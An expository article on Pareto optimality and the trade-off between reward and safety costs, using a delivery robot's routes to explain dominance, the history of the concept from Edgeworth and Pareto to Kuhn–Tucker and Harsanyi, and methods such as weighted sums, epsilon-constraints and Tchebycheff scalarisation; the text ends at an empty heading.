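# Pareto optimality and the trade-off between reward and safety

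## What it means for a policy to be Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality is a standard for comparing options on several measures at once. An option is Pareto optimal when no other available option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The term is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who applied the idea to economic efficiency and the distribution of income. Engineers later applied it to problems with conflicting aims, such as finding a drug that is potent but has few side effects. AI researchers now use it to describe the conflict between how well a learning agent does its task and how much harm it causes while doing it.

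*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes an everyday conflict between objectives, in which a traveller can go by car or by subway. The car may be faster and more comfortable, but it costs more and is less reliable in a city with traffic jams. Neither choice is a mistake. Pareto optimality is a test for mistakes such as hiring a car that is slower, more expensive, less comfortable and less reliable than another available car.

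### Five routes for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can take five routes across a town. Each route has a reward, which is higher when parcels arrive sooner, and an expected collision cost, which is the average damage the robot does by bumping into things. These two quantities are the objectives, and the owner wants the reward high and the cost low. For now, the robot must choose one route and always take it.

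| Route | Reward | Expected collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 9 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. To write this as a formula it helps to put a minus sign in front of the cost, so that larger is better throughout. Route A then has the values (10, −8). If $v_i(x)$ is the value of option $x$ on objective $i$, then $x$ dominates $y$ exactly when

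$$v_i(x) \ge v_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad v_j(x) > v_j(y) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

Books on optimisation often reverse signs so that every objective is minimised, as *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) does. This doesn't change which policies are Pareto optimal.

Route B dominates route D because it has more reward (6 against 5) and less cost (5 against 6). Route A dominates route E because it has the same reward and one unit less cost. In each of the other eight pairs, one route has more reward and the other has less cost. So A, B and C are Pareto optimal, and D and E are not. The Pareto front is the set of reward and cost values of the Pareto optimal options, here (10, 8), (6, 5) and (4, 2).

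Definitions of the Pareto front vary slightly. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as a set of options, while *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as a set of values, to avoid redundancy. The difference matters only when several options have exactly the same values, because the set of options then includes each of them, while the set of values includes their shared values only once.

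Route E meets only a weaker version of the definition. An option is weakly Pareto optimal when no available option is strictly better on every objective. E passes this test because no route has a reward above its 10, but it is not Pareto optimal because A has the same reward and is safer. Route D fails both tests because B is better on both objectives. The weaker definition is still useful in computation. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, point out that weakly Pareto optimal solutions are sometimes easier to generate than Pareto optimal ones.

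Pareto optimality also has a stricter version. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming*, a paper on planning radiation treatment, calls a solution strictly Pareto optimal when no other solution is at least as good on every objective. Routes A, B and C all pass this test. If the town opened a sixth route with the same reward (10) and cost (8) as A, both routes would be Pareto optimal, but neither would be strictly so.

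One more reference mark is the ideal point, which combines the best value of each objective taken separately. For the robot it is

$$(\max \text{reward}, \; \min \text{cost}) = (10, 2).$$

The 10 comes from A or E and the 2 comes from C. No route offers both. If one did, it would dominate every other route and the owner would face no trade-off. The worst values on the front, a reward of 4 and a cost of 8, make up what Miettinen and her colleagues call the nadir point. From the ideal and nadir points, a decision maker can see how much each objective varies along the front. Without a full list of the options, the nadir point is much harder to calculate than the ideal point.

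### Why dominance does not choose a winner

With one objective, either one option scores higher than the other or the two tie. Dominance is only a strict partial order. No option dominates itself, and if $x$ dominates $y$ and $y$ dominates $z$, then $x$ dominates $z$, but in many pairs neither option dominates the other. Emmerich and Deutz show that these properties rule out cycles, in which $x$ dominates $y$, $y$ dominates $z$ and $z$ dominates $x$. Any finite list of options therefore contains at least one that nothing else on the list dominates, even if all the options are bad.

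Removing dominated options always leaves at least one, and usually several. In the example, it removes two routes but doesn't rank A, B and C. Moving from C to B adds 2 units of reward and 3 of cost, and moving from B to A adds 4 of reward and another 3 of cost. Miettinen and colleagues call the ratio between such changes a trade-off. They distinguish it from the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one objective that a person would willingly give up for a given amount of another. The trade-off depends on the town's streets, but the marginal rate of substitution depends on the owner and can't be worked out from a table of routes. Miettinen (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, concludes that because Pareto optimal points have no mathematical order, choosing among them requires somebody's preferences.

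A policy on the front does not necessarily dominate every policy off it. Route C is on the front and route D is not, but C does not dominate D, because D has the higher reward. A person could prefer D to C without error, but would be wrong to overlook B, which dominates D.

Miettinen also holds that a rational person's final choice is always Pareto optimal if the problem is correctly specified. That condition matters because, as she and her co-authors warn in the later work, the true set of Pareto optimal options may stay unknown if the analyst has left out an objective or only roughly approximated one. Suppose that D is the only route that avoids a hospital entrance. D looks like a mistake on reward and collisions alone. If we add disturbance to patients as a third objective, B no longer dominates D, and D joins the front.

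The result also depends on which options exist. A new cycle path with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 would dominate A, B, D and E, and only C would remain Pareto optimal alongside it. A would be dominated even though its own reward and cost had not changed. An option is Pareto optimal only relative to a particular set of options and objectives.

### Why the label does not mean "safe"

A robot that always takes the fastest acceptable route (A) and a robot that always takes the safest one (C) are both Pareto optimal. Among the options that share the highest reward, the one with the lowest cost is Pareto optimal however large that cost is, because any option with a lower cost must also have a lower reward. A would still be Pareto optimal if its collision cost were 800 and E's were 900.

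A dominated option can even be safer than a Pareto optimal one. Route D has an expected cost of 6 and route A has one of 8, so an owner who switched from D to A because A is Pareto optimal would get more collisions. A robot's behaviour is Pareto optimal if it can't be made safer without losing reward, or faster without becoming less safe. This is useful to know because nobody has a reason to refuse an improvement in reward or safety that doesn't worsen the other. But a Pareto optimal robot may still have more collisions than is tolerable.

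### From routes to policies

A real robot does not choose a route once in the morning. It makes a decision at every corner, and what happens next is partly a matter of chance. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (the robot's position, say, and the traffic around it) and takes an action $a$ (turn, wait, drive on). The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward. Roijers and colleagues write the whole model as a list of six items,

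$$\langle S, A, T, R, \mu, \gamma \rangle,$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the possible states and actions, $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, $R$ gives the rewards and $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The last item, $\gamma$, is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In formulas it is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

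$$\pi(a \mid s).$$

A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state. Otherwise it is stochastic, meaning the agent chooses at random in at least one state. Each of the five routes corresponds to a deterministic policy. Letting the robot also pick its route at random makes more policies available, which can shift the Pareto front.

The return is the total discounted reward that the agent collects in a run,

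$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1},$$

where $r_{k+1}$ is the reward that arrives at step $k+1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. Since chance affects every run, trainers normally aim at the expected return of a policy, $J_R(\pi)$, which is the average of $G$ over the runs that the policy could produce.

Cost works in the same way. At each step the environment issues a second number, $c_{k+1}$, that counts harm or rule-breaking (zero if nothing happened, more for a collision), and the expected total is

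$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

The table's two columns give the expected return $J_R$ and expected cost $J_C$ of five policies. One policy dominates another when its expected return is at least as high, its expected cost is at least as low, and at least one of the two is strictly better. Hayes and colleagues note that trainers can look for the best policy when there is a single expected return, but when there are several, they cannot say which policy is best until somebody supplies information about priorities.

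Averages also hide how costs are spread across runs, which matters for safety. An expected cost of 5 may mean a scrape of size 5 on every trip or a crash of size 500 on one trip in a hundred, and a front drawn from expected values treats the two as equal. Hayes and colleagues therefore separate cases in which people care about the average over many runs from cases in which they care about how each run turns out. Their example of the second kind is medical treatment, because a patient lives with the result of their own treatment and not with the average over all patients.

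### Three ways to pose the problem

One option for an engineer with two objectives is to have a computer find the whole front. For the robot, this gives the list A, B, C with their values, and the owner picks from it. Emmerich and Deutz call this approach a posteriori, because the preferences come after the search. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs in advance. The approach also lets people change their minds. The traveller in the car and subway example may want a different balance on the day of an important meeting, and can switch policies without any new computation. However, Miettinen warns that generating the set can take a lot of computation, and that with more than two objectives a person may struggle to take in the result.

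Another possibility is to set a limit $d$ on the expected cost and ask for the highest return within it:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

With $d = 5$ the answer is B, with $d = 2$ it is C, and with $d = 1$ no route qualifies. A limit makes safety different from an ordinary objective. Any policy that exceeds the limit ranks below every policy that meets it, however high its reward, as Roijers and colleagues stress. Below the limit, though, reducing the cost further does not improve a policy's rank. If the owner sets $d = 9$, routes A and E both qualify with a reward of 10, and a program that compares only rewards may well return E. Emmerich and Deutz warn more generally that setting limits on all objectives but one can produce solutions that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

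The engineer can also merge the objectives into one number and maximise that. The simplest version charges a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi).$$

With a penalty weight of 0.5, route A comes first with 10 − 4 = 6. With a weight of 2, route C comes first with 4 − 4 = 0, and every other route scores below zero. Route B doesn't come first at any weight, which is a known limitation of weighted sums. This formulation is convenient because ordinary training methods can handle a single number. But the engineer has to choose the weight before seeing what behaviour it leads to, and Hayes and colleagues object that in practice this means trying one set of weights after another until the behaviour looks acceptable. Whoever writes the reward function then makes a judgement that belongs to the owner or the public.

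They add that merging objectives into one number makes it hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and somebody asks why it did not swerve. An agent trained on one number can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have cut the chance of hitting the vase to almost zero but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The family could then tell whether the robot had misjudged the risk to the dog or given that risk too much weight.

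## Origins in economics and mathematical programming, 1881 to 1955

Pareto optimality began as an answer to a question about bargaining. In a bargain between two people, each has a separate interest and no reason to care about the other's, whereas the delivery robot's reward and collision cost both matter to the same owner.

### Edgeworth's contract curve

Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), asked where two people would stop negotiating. He imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. Their contract has two terms, the wages $x$ that Crusoe pays and the labour $y$ that Friday gives, and each man's satisfaction depends on both. Suppose that Crusoe would pay up to 3 coins for one more hour of work and Friday would do it for 2. At 2.5 coins both men gain, so they have a reason to change the contract. They run out of such deals only when the two prices meet. Edgeworth called a contract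 a settlement if it "cannot be varied with the consent of all the parties". Writing $P$ for Crusoe's satisfaction and $\Pi$ for Friday's, he derived the condition

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial P}{\partial y}\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial x} = 0.$$

The points that satisfy this equation form the contract curve. Some of them are not settlements, because the equation also holds where both parties want to move in the same direction. Edgeworth illustrated this with two spheres, whose heights above the page represent the two parties' satisfaction. The contract curve is the straight line through the two centres. Between the centres, moving along the line makes one party more satisfied and the other less. Beyond either centre, both parties gain by moving back towards it, so the points there are not settlements.

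On the part of the curve that matters to Crusoe and Friday, each end leaves one of them no better off than with no contract, so they push in opposite directions. Edgeworth saw this deadlock as the characteristic evil of such contracts. He argued that competition among many traders would remove it, but that two isolated people need an arbitrator, who should aim for the greatest total happiness.

An arbitrator who adds up happiness must compare one person's with another's. Edgeworth accepted this and proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit, counted equally for everyone. He admitted that such units are hard to tell apart. His equations for larger groups also contain an early expression similar to the weighted sum. At a settlement among $m$ people, there are multipliers $l_i$ for which a small change in the terms leaves $l_1P_1 + l_2P_2 + \dots + l_mP_m$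 unchanged. These multipliers differ between settlements, and the mathematics does not determine which set to use.

### Pareto's criterion

Vilfredo Pareto wanted to judge an economy without comparing people's satisfactions. He was a former railway engineer who, according to Econlib, did not study economics seriously until he was forty-two. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces his interest to his political support for free trade and his hope of proving, with economic theory alone, that free competition serves society best.

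In his first proof, in 1894, Pareto added up people's satisfactions after converting each into an amount of one good. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions have no common unit, so their total is meaningless. Pareto revised the proof to add only goods. Suppose a small change in production is worth 3 kg of wheat to Anna and leaves Bruno worse off by the equivalent of 2 kg. Nobody can say whether Anna's pleasure exceeds Bruno's displeasure, but if Anna gives Bruno 2.5 kg, both are better off. As long as the total gains in wheat exceed the total losses, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off.

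After a dispute with the mathematician Gaetano Scorza in 1902, Pareto put the criterion into the form that he kept in his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906). Society is at a maximum when any small movement away from its position benefits some people and harms others. If $\delta\Phi_i$ is the change in person $i$'s satisfaction and $\varphi_{ia}$ is the satisfaction that $i$ gets from a little more of good $a$, the condition is

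$$\frac{\delta\Phi_1}{\varphi_{1a}} + \frac{\delta\Phi_2}{\varphi_{2a}} + \dots + \frac{\delta\Phi_n}{\varphi_{na}} = 0.$$

Each fraction is an amount of good $a$, such as Anna's 3 kg of wheat. Pareto's wording covers only small movements, whereas the modern definition compares an option with every available alternative.

The criterion did not give Pareto the political result he wanted. Mornati reports that by 1906 he had concluded that pure economics could not decide between private property and collectivism. One difficulty was that, to reach the maximum, a producer with fixed costs would have to charge customers a lump sum and then sell each unit at the cost of making one more. Pareto thought a collectivist state could do this but competing private firms could not.

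### Very unequal optima

The standing objection to Pareto optimality is that it allows very unequal divisions. If three people share a cake and one of them gets all of it, the division is Pareto optimal as long as that person wants all of it. The encyclopedia entry *Pareto Optimum* points out that an economy has infinitely many Pareto optimal allocations. The criterion does not rank them, just as it does not rank the robot's routes A, B and C. Knut Wicksell made a related objection in 1897, arguing that when traders own unequal amounts, a price other than the competitive one can raise their total satisfaction. His argument relies on adding satisfactions across people, which Pareto had given up.

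Economists usually reply that a society should separate the question of how much it produces from how it divides the product. Pareto gave an example in 1894, when he still added different people's satisfactions together. Competition produces a total of 100, of which one man, Caius, gets 10 and everyone else gets 90. To raise Caius to 20, the state could interfere with production, which might cut the total to 80 and leave the others with 60. Or it could transfer 10 to Caius without interfering with production, which would leave the others with 80. Later economists developed this idea into the second welfare theorem. Under ideal conditions, which include well-behaved preferences and a complete set of competitive markets, a society can reach any Pareto optimal allocation through trade if it first redistributes wealth by lump-sum transfers.

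This reply answers the objection only if somebody makes the transfers. Real taxes depend on what people earn or buy, so they change behaviour and shrink the total. Even with perfect transfers, somebody has to decide how much Caius should get. In 1913 Pareto argued that this decision needs weights. Each citizen attaches a weight to everyone's welfare, including their own. A humanitarian, for example, might give criminals a high weight and their victims a low one. The government then weights the citizens' views according to its own aims. The result is a weighted sum of changes in satisfaction, with weights set through politics.

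### From persons to objectives

Around 1950, several mathematicians and economists applied the same definition to problems that did not involve competing people. Tjalling Koopmans (1951), in *Analysis of Production as an Efficient Combination of Activities*, studied a planner who must combine industrial processes that turn some goods into others. He called a combination of outputs efficient if the planner could not get more of one desired good without getting less of another. Steel and wheat, for example, have no common unit, just as Crusoe's and Friday's interests had none, but the planner can assign them prices. If steel is priced at 3 per tonne and wheat at 1, the plan with the highest total value is efficient, since any plan with more of one good and no less of the other would have a higher value.

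Kuhn and Tucker, in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951), extended this to objectives of any kind. Their vector maximum problem has $p$ objectives $g_1(x), \dots, g_p(x)$ and constraints $f_h(x) \ge 0$, with every component of $x$ at least zero. A solution is an $x^0$ that is Pareto optimal among the $x$ that satisfy the constraints. They wanted to know when maximising a weighted sum of the objectives would find such a solution, because mathematicians already had methods for a single objective.

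They noticed that some solutions cause trouble. Take one variable $x \ge 0$ and two objectives,

$$g_1(x) = x, \qquad g_2(x) = 2x - x^2.$$

Both objectives rise until $x = 1$. After that, $g_1$ keeps rising and $g_2$ falls, so every $x \geq 1$ is Pareto optimal. With positive weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, the weighted sum reaches its maximum at $x = 1 + v_1/(2v_2)$. Equal weights give $x = 1.5$, and a weight on $g_2$ fifty times as large as that on $g_1$ gives $x = 1.01$, but no positive weights give exactly $x = 1$. If $g_1$ were a robot's reward and $g_2$ its safety, the safest setting would be Pareto optimal, but maximizing the weighted sum would not select it if reward had any positive weight.

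The problem arises because $g_2$ is flat at its maximum. Moving from 1 to 1.01 raises $g_1$ by 0.01 and lowers $g_2$ by only 0.0001, and the ratio of gain to loss grows as the step shrinks. Kuhn and Tucker argued that people would naturally accept so small a loss for such a gain. They therefore restricted their theorem to "proper" solutions, where no small permitted step raises one objective at a first-order rate without lowering another at a first-order rate.

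Their equivalence theorem has three conditions. All the objectives and constraint functions must be differentiable. They must also be concave, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never rises above the graph. And the edge of the permitted region must not have certain sharp points, such as an outward cusp. Then $x^0$ is a proper solution if and only if there are strictly positive weights $v_k$ and non-negative multipliers $u_h^0$ for which $x^0$ and $u^0$ form a saddle point of

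$$\phi(x,u) = \sum_k v_k g_k(x) + \sum_h u_h f_h(x).$$

At a saddle point, $x^0$ maximises $\phi$ with the multipliers fixed at $u^0$, and $u^0$ minimises it with $x$ fixed at $x^0$, so $x^0$ maximises the weighted sum of objectives within the constraints. The $v_k$ act as prices on the objectives, and the $u_h$ as prices on the constraints. Without concavity, a proper solution still satisfies the corresponding conditions on slopes, but a point that satisfies them may not be a solution.

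### How much a weighted sum can reach

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell (1953), in *Admissible Points of Convex Sets*, showed that, under certain conditions, every Pareto optimal point either maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights or is the limit of points that do. Woo and Goodrich (2003), in *Maximal Points of Convex Sets in Locally Convex Topological Vector Spaces*, give these conditions as a non-empty, convex and compact set of achievable values, compared by ordinary dominance. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and in ordinary space it is compact if it is bounded and includes its edge. In Kuhn and Tucker's example (with an upper limit on $x$, and with worse pairs of values counted as available), the point at $x = 1$ is such a limit, so raising the weight on $g_2$ enough brings the maximising point as close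 to it as desired.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *proof of fungibility theorem*, sets out the geometrical argument that shows why convexity matters. At a Pareto optimal point of a convex set, a flat surface can be placed so that it touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. The tilt of the surface gives the weights. The five robot routes are separate points and don't form a convex set, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and route B can be Pareto optimal without coming first at any weight.

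Some of the weights set by the tilt may also be zero, and then the weighted sum can select dominated points. If the robot's owner gives cost no weight, route E ties with route A, even though A dominates E. This cannot happen when every weight is positive, whether or not the set is convex, because a dominating option would have a higher sum.

The limit of a sequence of selected points can also fail to be Pareto optimal, but only with three or more objectives. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a solid shaped like a tilted cone. As the weights change, the selected points move along its curved base towards (0, 1, 0), but the solid also contains (0, 1, 1), which dominates that limit. Che and colleagues describe the Pareto optimal points of a closed convex set exactly by maximising a weighted sum in rounds. Each round chooses among the options that tied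 for first in the round before. Early rounds may give some objectives zero weight, but the last gives every objective a positive weight. A point is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives some such sequence, which never needs more rounds than there are objectives. For the robot, a round on reward alone keeps A and E, and a second round that also counts cost keeps only A.

### Harsanyi's theorem

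In all this work weights are a device for finding efficient points. John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a reason to think that a society's own preferences should be a weighted sum. He assumed that each person maximises expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number and ranking gambles by their average. He assumed that society does the same, with the same probabilities. And he assumed that society respects unanimity, so that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. Then society's utility for any gamble $p$ must be

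$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b,$$

where the $a_i$ and $b$ are constants. If society must also prefer a gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The proof starts from unanimity, which implies that two gambles giving everybody the same utilities have the same social value, so $W$ depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between gambles $p$ and $q$, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for $p$ and $q$. Since society also maximises expected utility, the social value is halfway between $W(p)$ and $W(q)$. With a biased coin, both averages are weighted by the coin's probabilities. So $W$ changes at a constant rate along every straight line between two lists of utilities, and a function with this property is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

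Suppose Ann and Bo each get a utility of 1 from owning a house, 0 from having none, and 0.5 from sharing it. Both are indifferent between sharing the house and tossing a coin for it, so under the assumptions society must be indifferent too, even though the coin toss leaves one of them with nothing. Critics who care about equality reject the assumptions for this reason. Defenders reply that if neither Ann nor Bo prefers sharing, it is hard to say on whose behalf society would object to the coin toss.

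Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. A person's utility scale has no natural unit, so doubling all of Ann's numbers and halving her weight leaves every social ranking the same. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until somebody puts Ann's and Bo's utilities on a common scale, which requires the comparison between people that Pareto had tried to avoid. Harsanyi thought people could make this comparison by imagining an equal chance of being in anyone's position.

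The argument also breaks down when people hold different beliefs. Suppose that Ann and Bo share a robot for a day, that Ann puts the chance of rain at 90% and that Bo puts it at 10%. Both would rather have the robot work for Ann if it rains and for Bo if it stays dry than split the day in half, because each expects 0.9 of a day instead of 0.5. A planner who weights them equally and has a single belief about the weather counts one day's work either way and is indifferent, against their unanimous preference. Philippe Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that the conflict is general: when people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, a society that maximises expected utility cannot respect unanimity, except in weak versions that let it copy one person. Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement of a single social belief and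 asked how a Pareto optimal agent would serve such people. Its starting weights $a_i$ apply to what each person expects by their own lights. After an observation $o$, the agent must act as if person $i$'s weight were

$$a_i \times P_i(o),$$

where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that person $i$ had given to $o$. If it rains, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bo, and the robot works for Ann. Bo may then regret the arrangement, but an agent that went back to equal weights would undo the deal from which both had expected to gain.

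## Methods for tracing a front, 1963 to 2007

Kuhn and Tucker showed when a Pareto optimal point maximises a weighted sum, but an engineer who wants to show an owner the whole front still needs a way to find its points. Most early methods use a scalarisation, a rule that combines the objectives into one number. They find the option with the best number, then change a setting and repeat. Miettinen and Hakanen (2017), in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?*, argue that a good method should produce only Pareto optimal solutions and be able to reach all of them.

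### Weighted sums and the routes they miss

The weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

$$\max_x \; w_1v_1(x) + \dots + w_kv_k(x), \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

Miettinen and Hakanen credit the weighting method to Gass and Saaty (1955) and Zadeh (1963). With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights matters, so the robot's owner can fix the weight on reward at 1 and vary only $\lambda$ in "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost". The solution is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal if every weight is positive or if no other option ties with it.

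The weighted sum can't always reach every Pareto optimal point, however. For route B to score at least as high as route A, the price must satisfy

$$6 - 5\lambda \ge 10 - 8\lambda, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \ge \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

For B to score at least as high as route C, it must satisfy

$$6 - 5\lambda \ge 4 - 2\lambda, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \le \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A wins when $\lambda$ is below 1, and C wins when it is above 1. At exactly 1, A and C tie with a score of 2, and B scores 1. B is therefore an unsupported point, meaning it is Pareto optimal but no weighted sum selects it.

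The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* explains this using a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. All points with the same score lie on a straight line of slope $\lambda$. Maximising the score means sliding that line towards more reward and less cost for as long as it touches an available point. The line through A and C has a slope of 1 and passes through a reward of 7 at a cost of 5. B has the same cost but a reward of only 6, so it sits in a dent below the line, and the last point the sliding line touches is always A or C.

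An engineer who tried a thousand weights would therefore find only two routes and might tell the owner that the town has no compromise between them. Miettinen and Hakanen remark that surprisingly few users of the method know about this problem. It is also hard to check for, because a simulator often computes the objectives and there is no formula for the shape of the front. The problem also arises beyond choices from a short list. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) construct a multi-step decision problem in which weighted sums miss some Pareto optimal deterministic policies.

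Arthur Geoffrion's work of 1968 helps to show what is wrong with B and what isn't. He turned Kuhn and Tucker's idea of a "proper" solution into a condition on exchange rates. A Pareto optimal option $x$ is properly efficient if there is a finite number $M$ such that, whenever another option $y$ is better on some objective $i$, it is worse on some objective $j$ with

$$\frac{v_i(y) - v_i(x)}{v_j(x) - v_j(y)} \le M.$$

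Kuhn and Tucker's point at $x = 1$ fails this test because the ratio there has no upper limit. Geoffrion proved that positive weights always give properly efficient solutions. He also proved that they can reach every such solution when the objectives are concave and the permitted set is convex. No exchange between B and another route has a ratio above 3/2, so B is properly efficient, and weighted sums miss it only because of the dent in the front.

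Weights are also an awkward way to state preferences. Miettinen and Hakanen doubt that the "relative importance" of an objective has a clear meaning, and they warn about objectives that rise and fall together. They cite P. Korhonen's example of choosing a spouse from three candidates on five objectives, in which the weights lead to the candidate who is worst on the most heavily weighted objective. The same could happen to the robot's owner if she gives safety a weight of 0.4 and delivery time, distance and battery use 0.2 each. A short, dangerous route that scores 1 on the last three and 0 on safety gets 0.6, while a long, safe route with the opposite scores gets 0.4. The short route wins because three of her four objectives favor shortness, so it is counted three times.

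### Limits instead of weights

Yacov Haimes and colleagues proposed another method in 1971. The engineer maximises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others. It is usually known as the epsilon-constraint method, after the Greek letter for the limits:

$$\max_x \; v_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_j(x) \ge \varepsilon_j \text{ for every } j \ne i.$$

The robot's cost limit $d$ is the two-objective case, with $\varepsilon = -d$ because costs are negated. As the owner raises $d$ from 2, the method selects C until $d$ reaches 5, then B until it reaches 8, and then A. It finds B despite the dent in the front because it doesn't use a line between A and C.

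Miettinen and Hakanen state that every solution is at least weakly Pareto optimal, and that it is Pareto optimal if it has no ties. A candidate is Pareto optimal if and only if it solves the problem whichever objective is optimised, with the limits on the others set at the candidate's own values. B passes this test because no route with a cost of at most 5 has more reward, and no route with a reward of at least 6 has a lower cost. E fails because A has the same reward and a lower cost.

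A limit can exclude a good option that lies just beyond it. An owner who sets $d = 4.9$ gets C, with a reward of 4, and does not learn that raising the limit by 0.1 would have added 2 units of reward. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Trying ten limits takes ten runs with two objectives, but trying every combination of ten limits takes a hundred runs with three objectives and a thousand with four.

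### Spacing the points

Even when a front has no dents, a method can crowd its points into one part of the front. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, traced this problem to the front's slope. Each choice of weights gives a point where the slope matches those weights, and because the slope rarely changes at an even rate, evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points.

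Suppose that the owner can set the robot's speed with a dial, and that at an expected cost $c$ between 1 and 9 its reward is $6\sqrt{c}$. The slope of this front at $c$ is $3/\sqrt{c}$. The weighted sum stops where the slope equals the price, so

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{c}} = \lambda, \quad \text{which gives} \quad c = \frac{9}{\lambda^2}.$$

The evenly spaced prices 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 give costs of 9, 4, 2.25, 1.44 and 1. Four of the five points are at the safe end, and none has a cost between 4 and 9. To get costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the owner would need prices of 3, 1.73, 1.34, 1.13 and 1, but she couldn't work these out without already knowing the front. Even spacing works even less well on a straight front, where every price but one selects an endpoint.

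Limits on cost do better here because the owner can ask for costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The rewards are still unevenly spaced, rising by 4.4 over the first step and by 2.1 over the last.

In 1998 Das and Dennis published a remedy called normal boundary intersection, and *Multiobjective Optimization* describes the steps. The engineer finds the best point for each objective, draws a line between them (a plane if there are three objectives), and marks evenly spaced starting points on it. From each starting point, a search runs at right angles to the line until it can go no further. For the robot with the dial, the line runs from a cost of 1 and a reward of 6 to a cost of 9 and a reward of 18. The table compares five points from each method, with distances measured on the plot of reward against cost.

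| Method | Costs of the five points | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced prices | 1, 1.44, 2.25, 4, 9 | 1.3 to 7.8 |
| Evenly spaced cost limits | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2.9 to 4.8 |
| Normal boundary intersection | 1, 2.4, 4.3, 6.5, 9 | 3.6 to 3.7 |

In lecture slides for an MIT course, de Weck and Willcox call the spacing remarkably even. They add that if the front has a deep enough dent, the search can end at points that aren't Pareto optimal, so the engineer may have to remove dominated points afterwards.

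### Distance from the ideal point

A third family of methods measures how far each option falls short of the ideal point, which for the five routes is a reward of 10 and a cost of 2. V. Joseph Bowman studied one such measure in 1976, and Ralph Steuer and Eng-Ung Choo built a method for decision makers on it in 1983. It takes its name from the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, in the older spelling Tchebycheff. The Tchebycheff distance counts only the worst shortfall:

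$$\min_x \; \max_i \; w_i\,\bigl(z_i^* - v_i(x)\bigr),$$

where $z_i^*$ is the ideal value of objective $i$. With both weights equal to 1, the distances are as follows.

| Route | Reward below 10 | Cost above 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B wins, and the plot again shows why. The points within a distance of 4 of the ideal point are those with a reward of at least 6 and a cost of at most 6. This region has a square corner, which fits into the dent where a straight line can't go. Route A wins if the weight on cost is less than 2/3 of the weight on reward, C wins if it is more than twice the weight on reward, and B wins in between.

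The effect of the weights depends on the units. If the owner recorded damage in a unit one third the size, every damage figure would triple and equal weights would select C instead of B. Miettinen and Hakanen suggest dividing each objective by roughly its range along the front. Across A, B and C, both objectives have a range of 6, so equal weights are already balanced.

The distance also has a kink wherever the worst shortfall switches from one objective to another. These kinks hamper gradient-based methods, though researchers have since developed a smoothed version of the distance.

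#### Why ties cause trouble

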